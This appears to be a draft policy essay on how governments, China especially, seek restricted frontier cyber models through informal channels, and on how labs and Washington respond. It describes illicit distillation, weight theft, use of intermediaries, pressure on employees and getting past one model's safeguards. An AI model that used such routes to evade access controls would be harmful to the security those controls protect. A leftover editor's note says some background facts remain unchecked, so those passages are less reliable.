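# How foreign governments seek restricted AI models through informal channels, and how laboratories can refuse

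## Restricted AI models and the informal routes to them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies normally sell access to such models to anyone who pays. Since April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each limited at least one model to organisations that the company or the US government had approved in advance, a practice called restricted release. Governments outside the approved group have strong reasons to want access. They can request it officially, but they can also start a conversation at a conference, buy a stake in the company, use an account in somebody else's name or chat informally with an engineer.

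Most of the restricted models stand out for their skill at finding faults in software. A vulnerability is a fault that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Whoever finds a vulnerability first can repair it or attack through it, and the search is much the same either way. So the same model can interest both a bank's security team and a foreign intelligence service.

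### What a government gains at each grade of access

A report that a government "asked for access" can mean any of four things, which differ greatly in what the government would get.

A briefing on results is the least a developer can give. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the model Claude Mythos Preview, the company was in talks with US officials about what the model could do in attack and defence. Officials who hear such a briefing learn how capable the most advanced models have become, and a rival also learns how far behind it is. They gain no new ability unless the briefing includes details of an unrepaired fault, which are useful to an attacker as they stand. For many such faults, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that will let the company prove later what it knew without revealing the details now.

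Supervised testing goes further, because a government's own experts set the tasks and see the results, for a limited purpose and on terms the developer accepts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview on simulated company networks. A state that does this no longer has to take the company's word, and it can choose tasks that reflect its own concerns. But it cannot use the model to check all the software its ministries run. The developer still takes some risk, because a tester acting in bad faith could build the test network as a copy of someone's real one and use the test to rehearse an attack.

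With query access, a customer sends the model questions and receives answers while the developer keeps the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer can log the traffic, filter it and cut it off. Anthropic keeps customers' data for its Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A government with query access can search its own systems for faults before an enemy does. It can also search other people's systems, unless the filters or logs expose it. Another use is distillation, in which the government collects answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. Anthropic claims that illicit distillation already happens on an industrial scale and can reproduce Claude's abilities without its safeguards, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*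 (2026).

The holder of a copy of the weights can run the model without logs or filters, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and keep it indefinitely. The holder does need a lot of computing hardware, and the copy becomes outdated as better models appear. But a developer that regrets sharing the weights cannot limit the holder's access by declining later requests, as it could after a briefing, a test or an account.

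### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic reported that in the preceding weeks its staff had used the model to find thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had found nearly all of them without human steering. One vulnerability had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that would detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs,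 and it planned to try new ones first on a less risky model.

White House advisers, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, have speculated that Anthropic had another reason to limit access, which is that it had less computing power than its competitors and could not have served a wider public. The claim appears in Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Anthropic's prices are partly consistent with it. Once free credits ran out, members were to pay $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments in which usage is counted), about three times what the company charged for the successor model in November. Both reasons can be true, but the difference matters to a government that has been refused, because new data centres would end a shortage of computing power but might not end a worry about misuse.

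The first users got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. Anthropic named eleven outside partners, all American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It admitted a further group of users that build or maintain critical software, without naming them in the announcement, and set aside up to $100 million in usage credits.

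Some counts of the first members include the named partners and others don't. Anthropic's launch text gives "over 40" organisations and Fortune (2026) gives roughly 40, both in addition to the eleven named partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), from June, gives roughly 50 initial partners, and *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's briefing for the US Congress, also gives about 50. The eleven partners bring the lower figures to a little over 50, so the counts agree.

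### How much the model could do

Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound formidable, so the British tests are a better measure of what those without access were missing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

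The harder kind of test simulates an attack on a whole company network. AISI's main simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control systems, though it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part rather than in the industrial systems.

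By May AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, so some of the improvement from three to six on "The Last Ones" may be luck. GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview a month earlier.

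These networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them, the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and the attack began with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. This capability mostly saves labour for a state that already has skilled hacking units, and a state without them would gain more.

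The advantage was also short-lived. Before these two models appeared, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can handle was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models beat that trend. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. A government denied access in April 2026 was therefore missing an advantage that would last months, although each new restricted model renews it.

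### Which models are restricted now

The list has changed several times as of November 2026. Anthropic now sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and blocks high-risk security work and most biology research, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and is available to vetted organisations, which can apply for it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The public can therefore now use the underlying model, but not with the looser safeguards, and anyone who can get past Fable's filters gets part of the way to Mythos without being vetted. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's business customers, even those outside the vetting programme for security work, can have Mythos 5.2 scan their code through a product named Claude Security.

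OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a small number of approved customers because it was concerned that the model could strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). The company rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. It claims that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown (The Indian Express, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to every customer in Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised attack testing.

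Google's restrictions have been brief. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September for selected security partners only. By 13 October it was offering the model to developers, businesses and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Gemini 4 Carbon went to a select group of cybersecurity defenders in late October and to paying users from 10 November (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). A government that wanted either model only had to wait about two weeks, which is easier than any informal approach.

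Besides the restricted models, there are others that no outsider can use. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models that many of their employees consider too powerful to release safely, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. That account comes from more than two dozen unnamed sources.

### Who can say yes

The developer is the obvious party to ask for access to a restricted model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (June 2026) presented the laboratories as a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. But a developer seldom works alone. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, who could reach Mythos Preview through its own service or through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A cloud company that opens and bills accounts also has to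 know who is behind them, and a weak check there can undo a careful choice by the developer.

The developer's home government is the third party, and within weeks of the Axios article it looked like the strongest. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI did so at the administration's request and added that such a process should not become the long-term default. By mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described an administration that dictated which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A foreign government may therefore do better to lobby the administration than the laboratories, and a laboratory that wants to admit a foreign partner may be unable to.

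### Formal and informal channels

A government has three formal ways to seek access to a restricted model. It can negotiate as a government. In early June, for example, the European Union reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. It can also use a law or order that the company must obey. Washington has strong legal power over American laboratories, while a foreign government usually has less power over a company whose offices and servers are abroad. Or it can apply as a customer, under its own name and for a stated purpose.

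At first, the only application route to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's launch announcement was for maintainers of open-source software, so a foreign ministry or research institute that wanted the model in April had no formal way to apply. The company later widened its Cyber Verification Program, which had covered its Opus and Sonnet models. Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three tiers that include a Mythos model.

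An informal channel is any route other than these three. The term does not imply wrongdoing, since it covers legal acts, such as asking a question over dinner, as well as illegal ones, such as using a stolen password. It applies to both rivals and allies, who can use the same routes.

Dialogue meetings are the gentlest of the informal routes. In a Track 2 dialogue, non-officials from two countries (scholars, retired officials, company staff) meet, often to prepare for or supplement official diplomacy. A government can use such a meeting to find out whether a request would be granted without formally making it, and can later deny having asked. The company's staff may not be able to tell whether another participant speaks for a ministry or only for himself. The best-known informal request, made by a Chinese think tank to Anthropic in Singapore in April 2026, was of this kind.

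Investment and partnership work through mutual interest. A state fund that buys shares in a laboratory, or a partner that offers land and power for a data centre, can expect technical meetings and previews of new models, and may never have to ask for them.

An intermediary is a person or firm that obtains access and passes it, or its results, to someone who could not get it directly. Google bars members of Fairwind, its programme for vetted security partners, from reselling or sharing their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Such a rule binds the partners who sign it but does not address those who lied about their identity.

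Employees are the fourth route and the only one that can yield every level of access, from gossip about test results to the model's weights. A foreign government may bribe or threaten an employee, or use elicitation, which means drawing protected information or favours out of someone through seemingly ordinary conversation. When a laboratory has shown a model to no outsiders, its employees may be the only human route to that model.

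The evidence is uneven, consisting of press reports that lean on unnamed sources, official records, companies' own documents and measurements, court cases and statistics on theft, one export order that Washington imposed and then lifted, and theoretical argument. Direct evidence of informal requests is scarce because they are meant to leave no document and both sides usually prefer silence afterwards. The cases that surface are probably a skewed sample, since a laboratory or employee that quietly agreed has much more reason to hide it than a laboratory that refused. Even formal acts can be poorly documented. The US Commerce Department never published the June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline, as the German Marshall Fund noted, and the public knows its terms largely from the company that received it.

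## The Singapore request of April 2026

On 12 May 2026 the New York Times reported that a representative of a Chinese think tank had approached Anthropic staff the month before, at a Singapore meeting convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. The representative wanted the company to change its restrictions so that China could have Mythos Preview, and Anthropic refused. *美中AI競爭升溫 紐時：中國智庫爭取Anthropic開放模型遭拒* (2026), a summary in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, reports that the White House National Security Council took a close interest once it heard of the approach. Some Trump administration officials concluded that Beijing was trying several routes to the most advanced American AI.

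Liberty Times had no sources of its own for this, so the case rests on one newspaper's unnamed informants, however many outlets have repeated it. The story also came out in the week President Trump was due in Beijing to meet Xi Jinping, with chip exports and controls on models among the expected topics. An official who wanted Trump to take a harder line had a reason to talk. This doesn't make me much more doubtful about the core of the account, since a meeting has witnesses and inventing it outright would be risky, but the alarm may be exaggerated.

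| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| A think-tank representative asked Anthropic to let China have Mythos | Reported fact, unnamed sources |
| Anthropic refused | Reported fact, unnamed sources |
| The National Security Council took a close interest | Reported fact, unnamed sources |
| Beijing was behind the approach, as one of several routes to American AI | Inference by some US officials |
| Who the representative was, and on whose instructions, if anyone's | Unknown |
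| What kind of access the representative had in mind | Unknown |

The last row matters because "China wanted Mythos" could mean either query access or a copy of the model's weights. A request to relax a company's restrictions most naturally means query access, perhaps for a few Chinese institutions, since that is what the restrictions deny. Nothing in the summary suggests that anyone asked for the weights. Readers will find the episode far more alarming if they imagine a copy of the model on a Chinese military server than if they imagine a monitored account at a bank.

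Opinion in Washington about the American lead over China also influenced the reaction. Liberty Times reports that some US officials and people in the industry believed Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had extended that lead from about six months to between nine months and a year. Others pointed out that China had caught up quickly before. To those who believed the lead had grown, a polite question in Singapore looked like an attempt to close the gap.

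### Did Beijing send the message?

China has few think tanks that are independent in the Western sense. In January 2015 the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for a "new type" of think tank that would serve policymaking under the Party's leadership. Some think tanks are tied more closely to the authorities than others. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations works under the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, while the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences reports to the State Council. University centres have more freedom, but the Party oversees their universities too. Think tank staff generally need permission to attend a meeting abroad, and their superiors usually expect a report afterwards.

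So some official body probably knew the representative was going to Singapore and later learned Anthropic's answer. The claim that Beijing was behind the request goes further. It could mean that a ministry drafted the message, that a ministry knew the subject would come up and did not object, or only that the representative expected the government to be pleased. The public evidence is consistent with all three, though American officials may have had intelligence that settles the matter.

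The content of the request doesn't show whether the person making it was acting on instructions, because a scholar worried about the networks of Chinese hospitals would have asked for much the same thing as a government envoy. Chinese scholars also often agree with their government without being told to. Wu Xinbo, director of the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that concern over the security challenge from US AI companies was "quite understandable", according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. Officials in Beijing reportedly held a similar view, but one would also expect a specialist on America to reach it independently.

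Evidence of coordination might include the same request from other Chinese participants at other meetings, an offer with terms that only a government could honour, or a formal follow-up. No such evidence has become public.

The representative may have acted purely on personal initiative, since conferences are a place for people to raise ideas. Doing so would have carried some risk, because access to a foreign model with obvious military uses is a sensitive subject, and a Chinese scholar who appeared to negotiate for the country without clearance could get into trouble at home.

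The request may have been a probe, as such meetings are often used that way, but this explanation also has a problem, because the answer was predictable. Anthropic already barred customers in China, and in September 2025 it had extended the ban to companies abroad that Chinese owners might control. The request could still have been meant to find out whether the company would make an exception for defensive work, or whether the decision was Anthropic's rather than the White House's. A refusal could also have been useful, since it would give the government a grievance to raise later.

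Any of these explanations is compatible with a sincere worry about defence, and officials in Beijing had voiced such a worry by August. According to the people who spoke to Bloomberg, the officials asked why Anthropic was denying China access to its systems for "normal purposes". Their question makes it somewhat more likely that the April request reflected an official view, but the refusal had been public for three months by then, and the officials could have taken up the complaint after reading about it.

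On balance, the representative probably had good reason to think that the government would welcome the request. Direct instruction is plausible and unproven.

Whether Beijing was behind the request matters little to Anthropic. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so the company would have to assume that the state could gain access to an account at a Chinese institute, even if the institute had asked entirely for itself. The question matters a good deal more to the White House, because Washington might want to reply to a diplomatic signal from Beijing but would not need to reply to a scholar's own idea.

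### The Chinese case for access

The strongest argument for the request starts from Anthropic's own claims. If Mythos Preview found serious faults in every major operating system and web browser, it found faults in software that runs Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies. The US government had access to the model, as did a group of companies whose named members were all American. American intelligence agencies break into foreign networks. A Chinese official responsible for the power grid therefore had to assume that a rival could search the grid's software with a better tool than any its defenders had.

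Repairs to shared software help with part of this problem, because a browser fix reaches users in Shanghai as well as Chicago, but they do not protect software written for the Chinese market. None of the named partners in Project Glasswing had much reason to examine Chinese industrial controllers or payment systems, which would be attractive targets for both criminals and states once other groups acquired models of the same class.

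China has also suffered this kind of harm. In 2017 the WannaCry worm spread around the world using an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost control of. Its victims included Chinese universities and petrol stations. Anyone who remembers this has little reason to trust a promise that the Americans will handle a dangerous capability responsibly.

A broader version of the argument is about fairness rather than defence. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote in September that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, describes the response from Chinese technologists as overwhelmingly supportive. This version is weaker than the defensive one because it is an argument against any restricted release and would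 apply equally to criminals.

The reply to the defensive argument is that a laboratory cannot separate access for defence from access for attack, because both involve the same search for faults. Limiting a Chinese customer to its own systems would not help much either, because those systems run Linux and the same open-source components as everybody else's. A fault found in a server in Chengdu usually exists in servers in Ohio too.

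Chinese regulation makes the overlap worse. Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them, often well before a patch is ready. Even a Chinese company with purely defensive intentions would therefore give the state a supply of unpatched vulnerabilities.

Anthropic gave its side in a paper on China in May. According to the summary in Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI*, the company feared that China could use a tool of this kind for offensive cyberattacks. It also argued that more capable models would speed up Chinese research in every field. The second concern would count against access even if the first could be solved, because Anthropic sells a general-purpose model, and one limited strictly to defensive security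 work would be a different product.

I find the reply convincing as a reason for the company to refuse, but it does not show that the Chinese worry is mistaken. The United States also keeps some vulnerabilities secret for its agencies to exploit, so China can answer each argument about what it might do with the model with a similar one about what America might already be doing with it.

As a compromise, Anthropic could examine Chinese software itself and tell the makers what it found, so that they would get the repairs without an account. This should appeal to a government that wanted only defence, and a refusal would suggest other aims. But the 48-hour rule would also apply to these reports, so the company could safely share only faults that affected nobody outside China or already had a repair. Beijing might also reasonably object to letting an American company with contracts on classified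 US networks look for flaws in Chinese infrastructure.

### What Track 2 talks are for

Liberty Times describes the Singapore meeting as a Track 2 dialogue, a format in which a government can drop an idea without losing face.

Such talks sometimes achieve what officials can't. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. The two governments disagreed about whether anyone could verify a ban on testing, and the private project showed that foreign monitors could work near the site.

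The case for informal talks is arguably better for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because companies hold so much of the knowledge. An engineer from a laboratory can explain how it tests a model before release, which a diplomat cannot do. The official channel has also been unreliable. Perfil's *China fija condiciones para negociar sobre IA con EE.UU*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says that Chinese officials were still seeking clarity on the agenda of the planned AI talks in the month before the September summit process began in earnest, partly to decide whom to send. In November Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, said that the Chinese saw an internal fight in Washington and did not "really know who they can talk to" (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

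Informal conversations also carry risks. A participant can use a friendly conversation to draw out information, and laboratory staff may know things about unreleased models that would be valuable even in outline. If a company employee says something encouraging out of politeness, a ministry may record it as an opening.

Judging by the public account, the Singapore request was close to harmless. Someone openly asked Anthropic for Mythos, and the company refused. Anthropic and the White House learned that people in China wanted the model badly enough to ask, and China gained nothing by asking. If officials treat such a request as a hostile operation, laboratories will have good reason to stop sending people, and Chinese institutes will send those who have the least to say. Beijing could also apply the same standard to American scholars who ask about Chinese models. People in China would still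 want Mythos, and their next attempt would probably take a form that no one at Anthropic could recognise and refuse.

The published summary contains no report of a participant offering money, pressing an employee for technical details or seeking private contact afterwards, any of which would have made the case different.

### Pressure from Beijing after the refusal

Chinese media had been hostile to Anthropic before the request. Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* recounts how, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Chinese outlets enjoyed seeing a firm that had warned Washington about China face national security restrictions itself. After the company's May paper, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) complained that a technology company was advising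 the US government on how to contain China, which was "clearly outside its lane". The article did not discuss the merits of the paper's proposals, one of which was to restrict Chinese laboratories' access to American models.

In June, a suspicion briefly surfaced that China had obtained Mythos anyway. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cited another publication's report that some in the US government suspected this, though that publication warned that the evidence was unclear. Anthropic responded that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company. On this evidence, the suspicion should not count as a second attempt.

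The reports in August concerned the government directly. Unnamed people cited in a Bloomberg report in The Business Times said that officials in Beijing saw the potential for models like Mythos to serve as an offensive weapon. The officials were drawing up possible responses, including sanctions on American AI companies or placing them on a restricted-entity list. The same people said that no immediate action was being prepared. The measures were for use if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, not to punish Anthropic for its refusal. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had floated sanctions in July over alleged theft of intellectual property, after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model that was said to rival some of the best American ones. China's Commerce Ministry responded to that threat by warning of "all necessary measures".

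China had retaliated in this way before. In June it placed export controls on two American rare-earth companies after the Pentagon added Alibaba and other large Chinese firms to a list of those it said supported the Chinese military. Such measures would have little immediate effect on Anthropic, however, because the company does not operate in China.

The criticism became public and more pointed on 30 August, when Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV that often signals official thinking, published a post titled "Anthropic has caught the American disease". Perfil reports that the post accused Claude of covert surveillance and of overstepping the limits on users' data. The post also said that "substantive" talks would require the United States to prove that its AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It added that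 the line between real security threats and mere technological competition "must be drawn jointly", as translated in Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

Earlier that month the same account had proposed a tiered system for releasing future models, in which access would depend on how powerful and risky they were. The account thereby conceded the principle behind restricted release, but left in dispute who should assign the tiers. On this view, Anthropic's mistake was to decide, alone or with Washington, that China should not have access.

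The accusations of surveillance are hard to reconcile with the request for access, because a Chinese power company should not want to run Claude on its own code if Claude spies on its users. Both positions may be sincere, since different parts of a government can want different things. Still, the tension between them helps to explain why an informal request would have suited Beijing. A formal request would have put on record that China wanted help from a company its media were calling dangerous.

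The next exchange followed a 12 September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called for slowing AI development worldwide, which he said would require Chinese cooperation, and also for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook.

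Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, addressed access more directly in an article published the same weekend. He wrote that some countries were using national security as a pretext for severely limiting other states' access to advanced technology (The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*). The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) took "certain nations" in the article to mean the United States. Chen was complaining about technology in general, including chips, so it would be a stretch to read the article as a renewed request for Mythos.

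In ABC News' report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China to work with it on the safety of frontier models while restricting China's access to computing power. The same question applies to restricting access to the models themselves. Zhang suggests that many Chinese listeners do not believe the stated reasons for the restrictions. Analysts in Beijing look for commercial or political motives behind what American AI leaders do, and tend to miss how sincerely some of them hold their views about democracy and authoritarian rule. Beijing may therefore take a principled refusal as a bargaining position, which would invite further requests.

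### Did access come up in the official talks?

The two governments began official discussions of AI in September, as part of their trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, with no detail. Four days after the meeting, the Chinese Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry also did not mention access to models.

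During Xi's state visit that week, the United States and China agreed on a continuing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for reporting incidents. The accounts differ mainly in wording. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) used "artificial intelligence". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments, and neither quoted passage addresses who may use which model.

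Bessent set out the American agenda before Trump's trip to Shenzhen in November. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the incident channel (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Sharing testing methods could give Chinese officials a better idea of what the restricted models can do, but it would not let them use one.

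Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese summary pledged greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chips were the more pressing dispute, since a new American rule against Chinese use of advanced chips in third countries took effect the same day, but the Chinese summary did not mention chip controls, as *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes. The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

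The omission of chips is a reason not to read too much into the silence about models. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* gives another. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included the agreement. A Chinese official could likewise have asked about Mythos in the same talks without the published record mentioning it.

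---

*Note to the editor, not part of the section: I did not use La Nación's copy of the New York Times article. The research tool had marked that article as not to be used or sought elsewhere, and the researcher's question about whether this covers the copy was still open. The section therefore omits the non-attribution rule, the setting beside the formal sessions, the replies from the embassy, Matt Sheehan and Anthropic, and the officials' "almost certainly" judgement. These can go in if you clear the copy. The background on Chinese think tanks and law, the 48-hour rule, WannaCry and the 1986 seismic project comes from general knowledge and needs checking, as no supplied page covers it.*

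## Requests from allied governments

Allied governments wanted Mythos too, and mostly said so in public. Finance ministers asked for it at press conferences, and a European Commission spokesperson commented on the talks with Anthropic as they progressed. This record is much better than the one for Singapore, but unnamed sources supply most of the detail about the bargaining, and no government has published the terms of its access.

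### Europe's first demands

Within days of the April announcement, the European Central Bank arranged a call with the chief risk officers of eurozone banks to ask how dangerous they thought Mythos was, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Investor.bg's *ЕЦБ проучва AI модела Mythos на Anthropic заедно с ръководителите на банките*. The ECB does not appear to have asked for the model, and its president, Christine Lagarde, praised Anthropic for holding it back. Some European bankers and officials told Bloomberg that they hoped to get unofficial information about Mythos at that week's meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, an informal channel that nobody in Washington seems to have objected to.

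On 21 April Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to get access to Mythos, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse, as Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos, modelul AI al Anthropic* reports. The eurozone's finance ministers discussed the subject on 4 May. Carlos Cuerpo, the Spanish economy minister, wanted early access for the whole EU and said that Europe could not be a second-class region, waiting for models its companies had to defend themselves against. Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, said the Commission was trying to get European companies, including banks, into the tests. Swissinfo's *El Eurogrupo vigilará el impacto de nuevos modelos de IA como Mythos* reports both statements.

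The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, disagreed. It warned that immediate, wide access would itself be a systemic risk, because such a strong offensive tool could overwhelm incident response teams if it were deployed without suitable defences (reported in Clubic's *Les USA veulent garder la main sur Claude Mythos*). Anthropic's own figures suggest that defenders were struggling to keep up. By June the first members of Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic described checking, disclosing and repairing them as the bottleneck. But a bank without access still has the flaws, so FINMA's point better supports admitting banks gradually than excluding them.

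### The White House objection

In April, Anthropic proposed admitting roughly 70 more companies and organisations, for a total of about 120, but administration officials told the company that they opposed this. The Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times attributes two reasons to unnamed people. Officials were concerned about security, and some also worried that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve so many more users without hampering the government's own use of the model. For the second reason, Clubic instead reports, without naming a source, that the secure facilities and oversight for a wider group did not exist yet.

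The Journal's two reasons, a shortage of computing power and the risk of leaked access, have little to do with nationality. They apply to a hospital in Ohio as much as to a bank in Frankfurt, since any new user needs computing power and adds another point from which access can leak. The computing argument also amounts to a claim that the US government should be served first, and an ally will react to that differently than to a warning about hackers.

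In May the White House went further and asked Anthropic not to extend Mythos to companies that run critical digital infrastructure, according to another Journal report, which Kyunghyang Shinmun's *한국 정부, ‘미토스 접근권’ 확보하나* (2026) summarises. European ministers were worried about these same companies.

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, twice as many as the White House had objected to. It said it had worked closely with the US government and others for several weeks. Nobody has publicly explained what changed between April and June, or whether officials approved the list or merely stopped objecting to it.

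### OpenAI's offer to the Commission

The Commission had meanwhile made no progress with Anthropic. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 May that it had held "four or five meetings" with the company. Anthropic had declined an invitation to a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, citing short notice. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy. He said Britain's AISI had a track record, whereas the Commission's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". Regnier's and Law's remarks are in Schaefer (2026), *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

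OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the European Commission access to a new cyber model. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's dealings with governments, made the offer in a letter and said that OpenAI had begun to contact member states. Schaefer describes a package for the AI Office, businesses and governments that includes the model GPT-5.5-Cyber and security briefings from OpenAI's engineers. Osborne added that laboratories like his "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety", which was also an indirect criticism of Anthropic.

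The offer was valuable because the ordinary GPT-5.5 had performed close to the level of the April version of Mythos Preview in AISI's tests, so the Commission could get much of what it wanted from a competitor. A refusal by one company generally works only if the others refuse too, which the big American laboratories do with China but did not do with Europe.

Some speakers at the 6 May hearing were less alarmed. Hans de Vries, formerly of ENISA's management board, told the members of parliament that companies were already successfully repairing their software with less sophisticated models on the market, and that he did not expect a "doomsday". If he was right, Europe's wait was more embarrassing than dangerous.

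### San Francisco, ENISA and the wait

Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask Anthropic in person for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* puts the meeting on 29 May. That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that the EU agency ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

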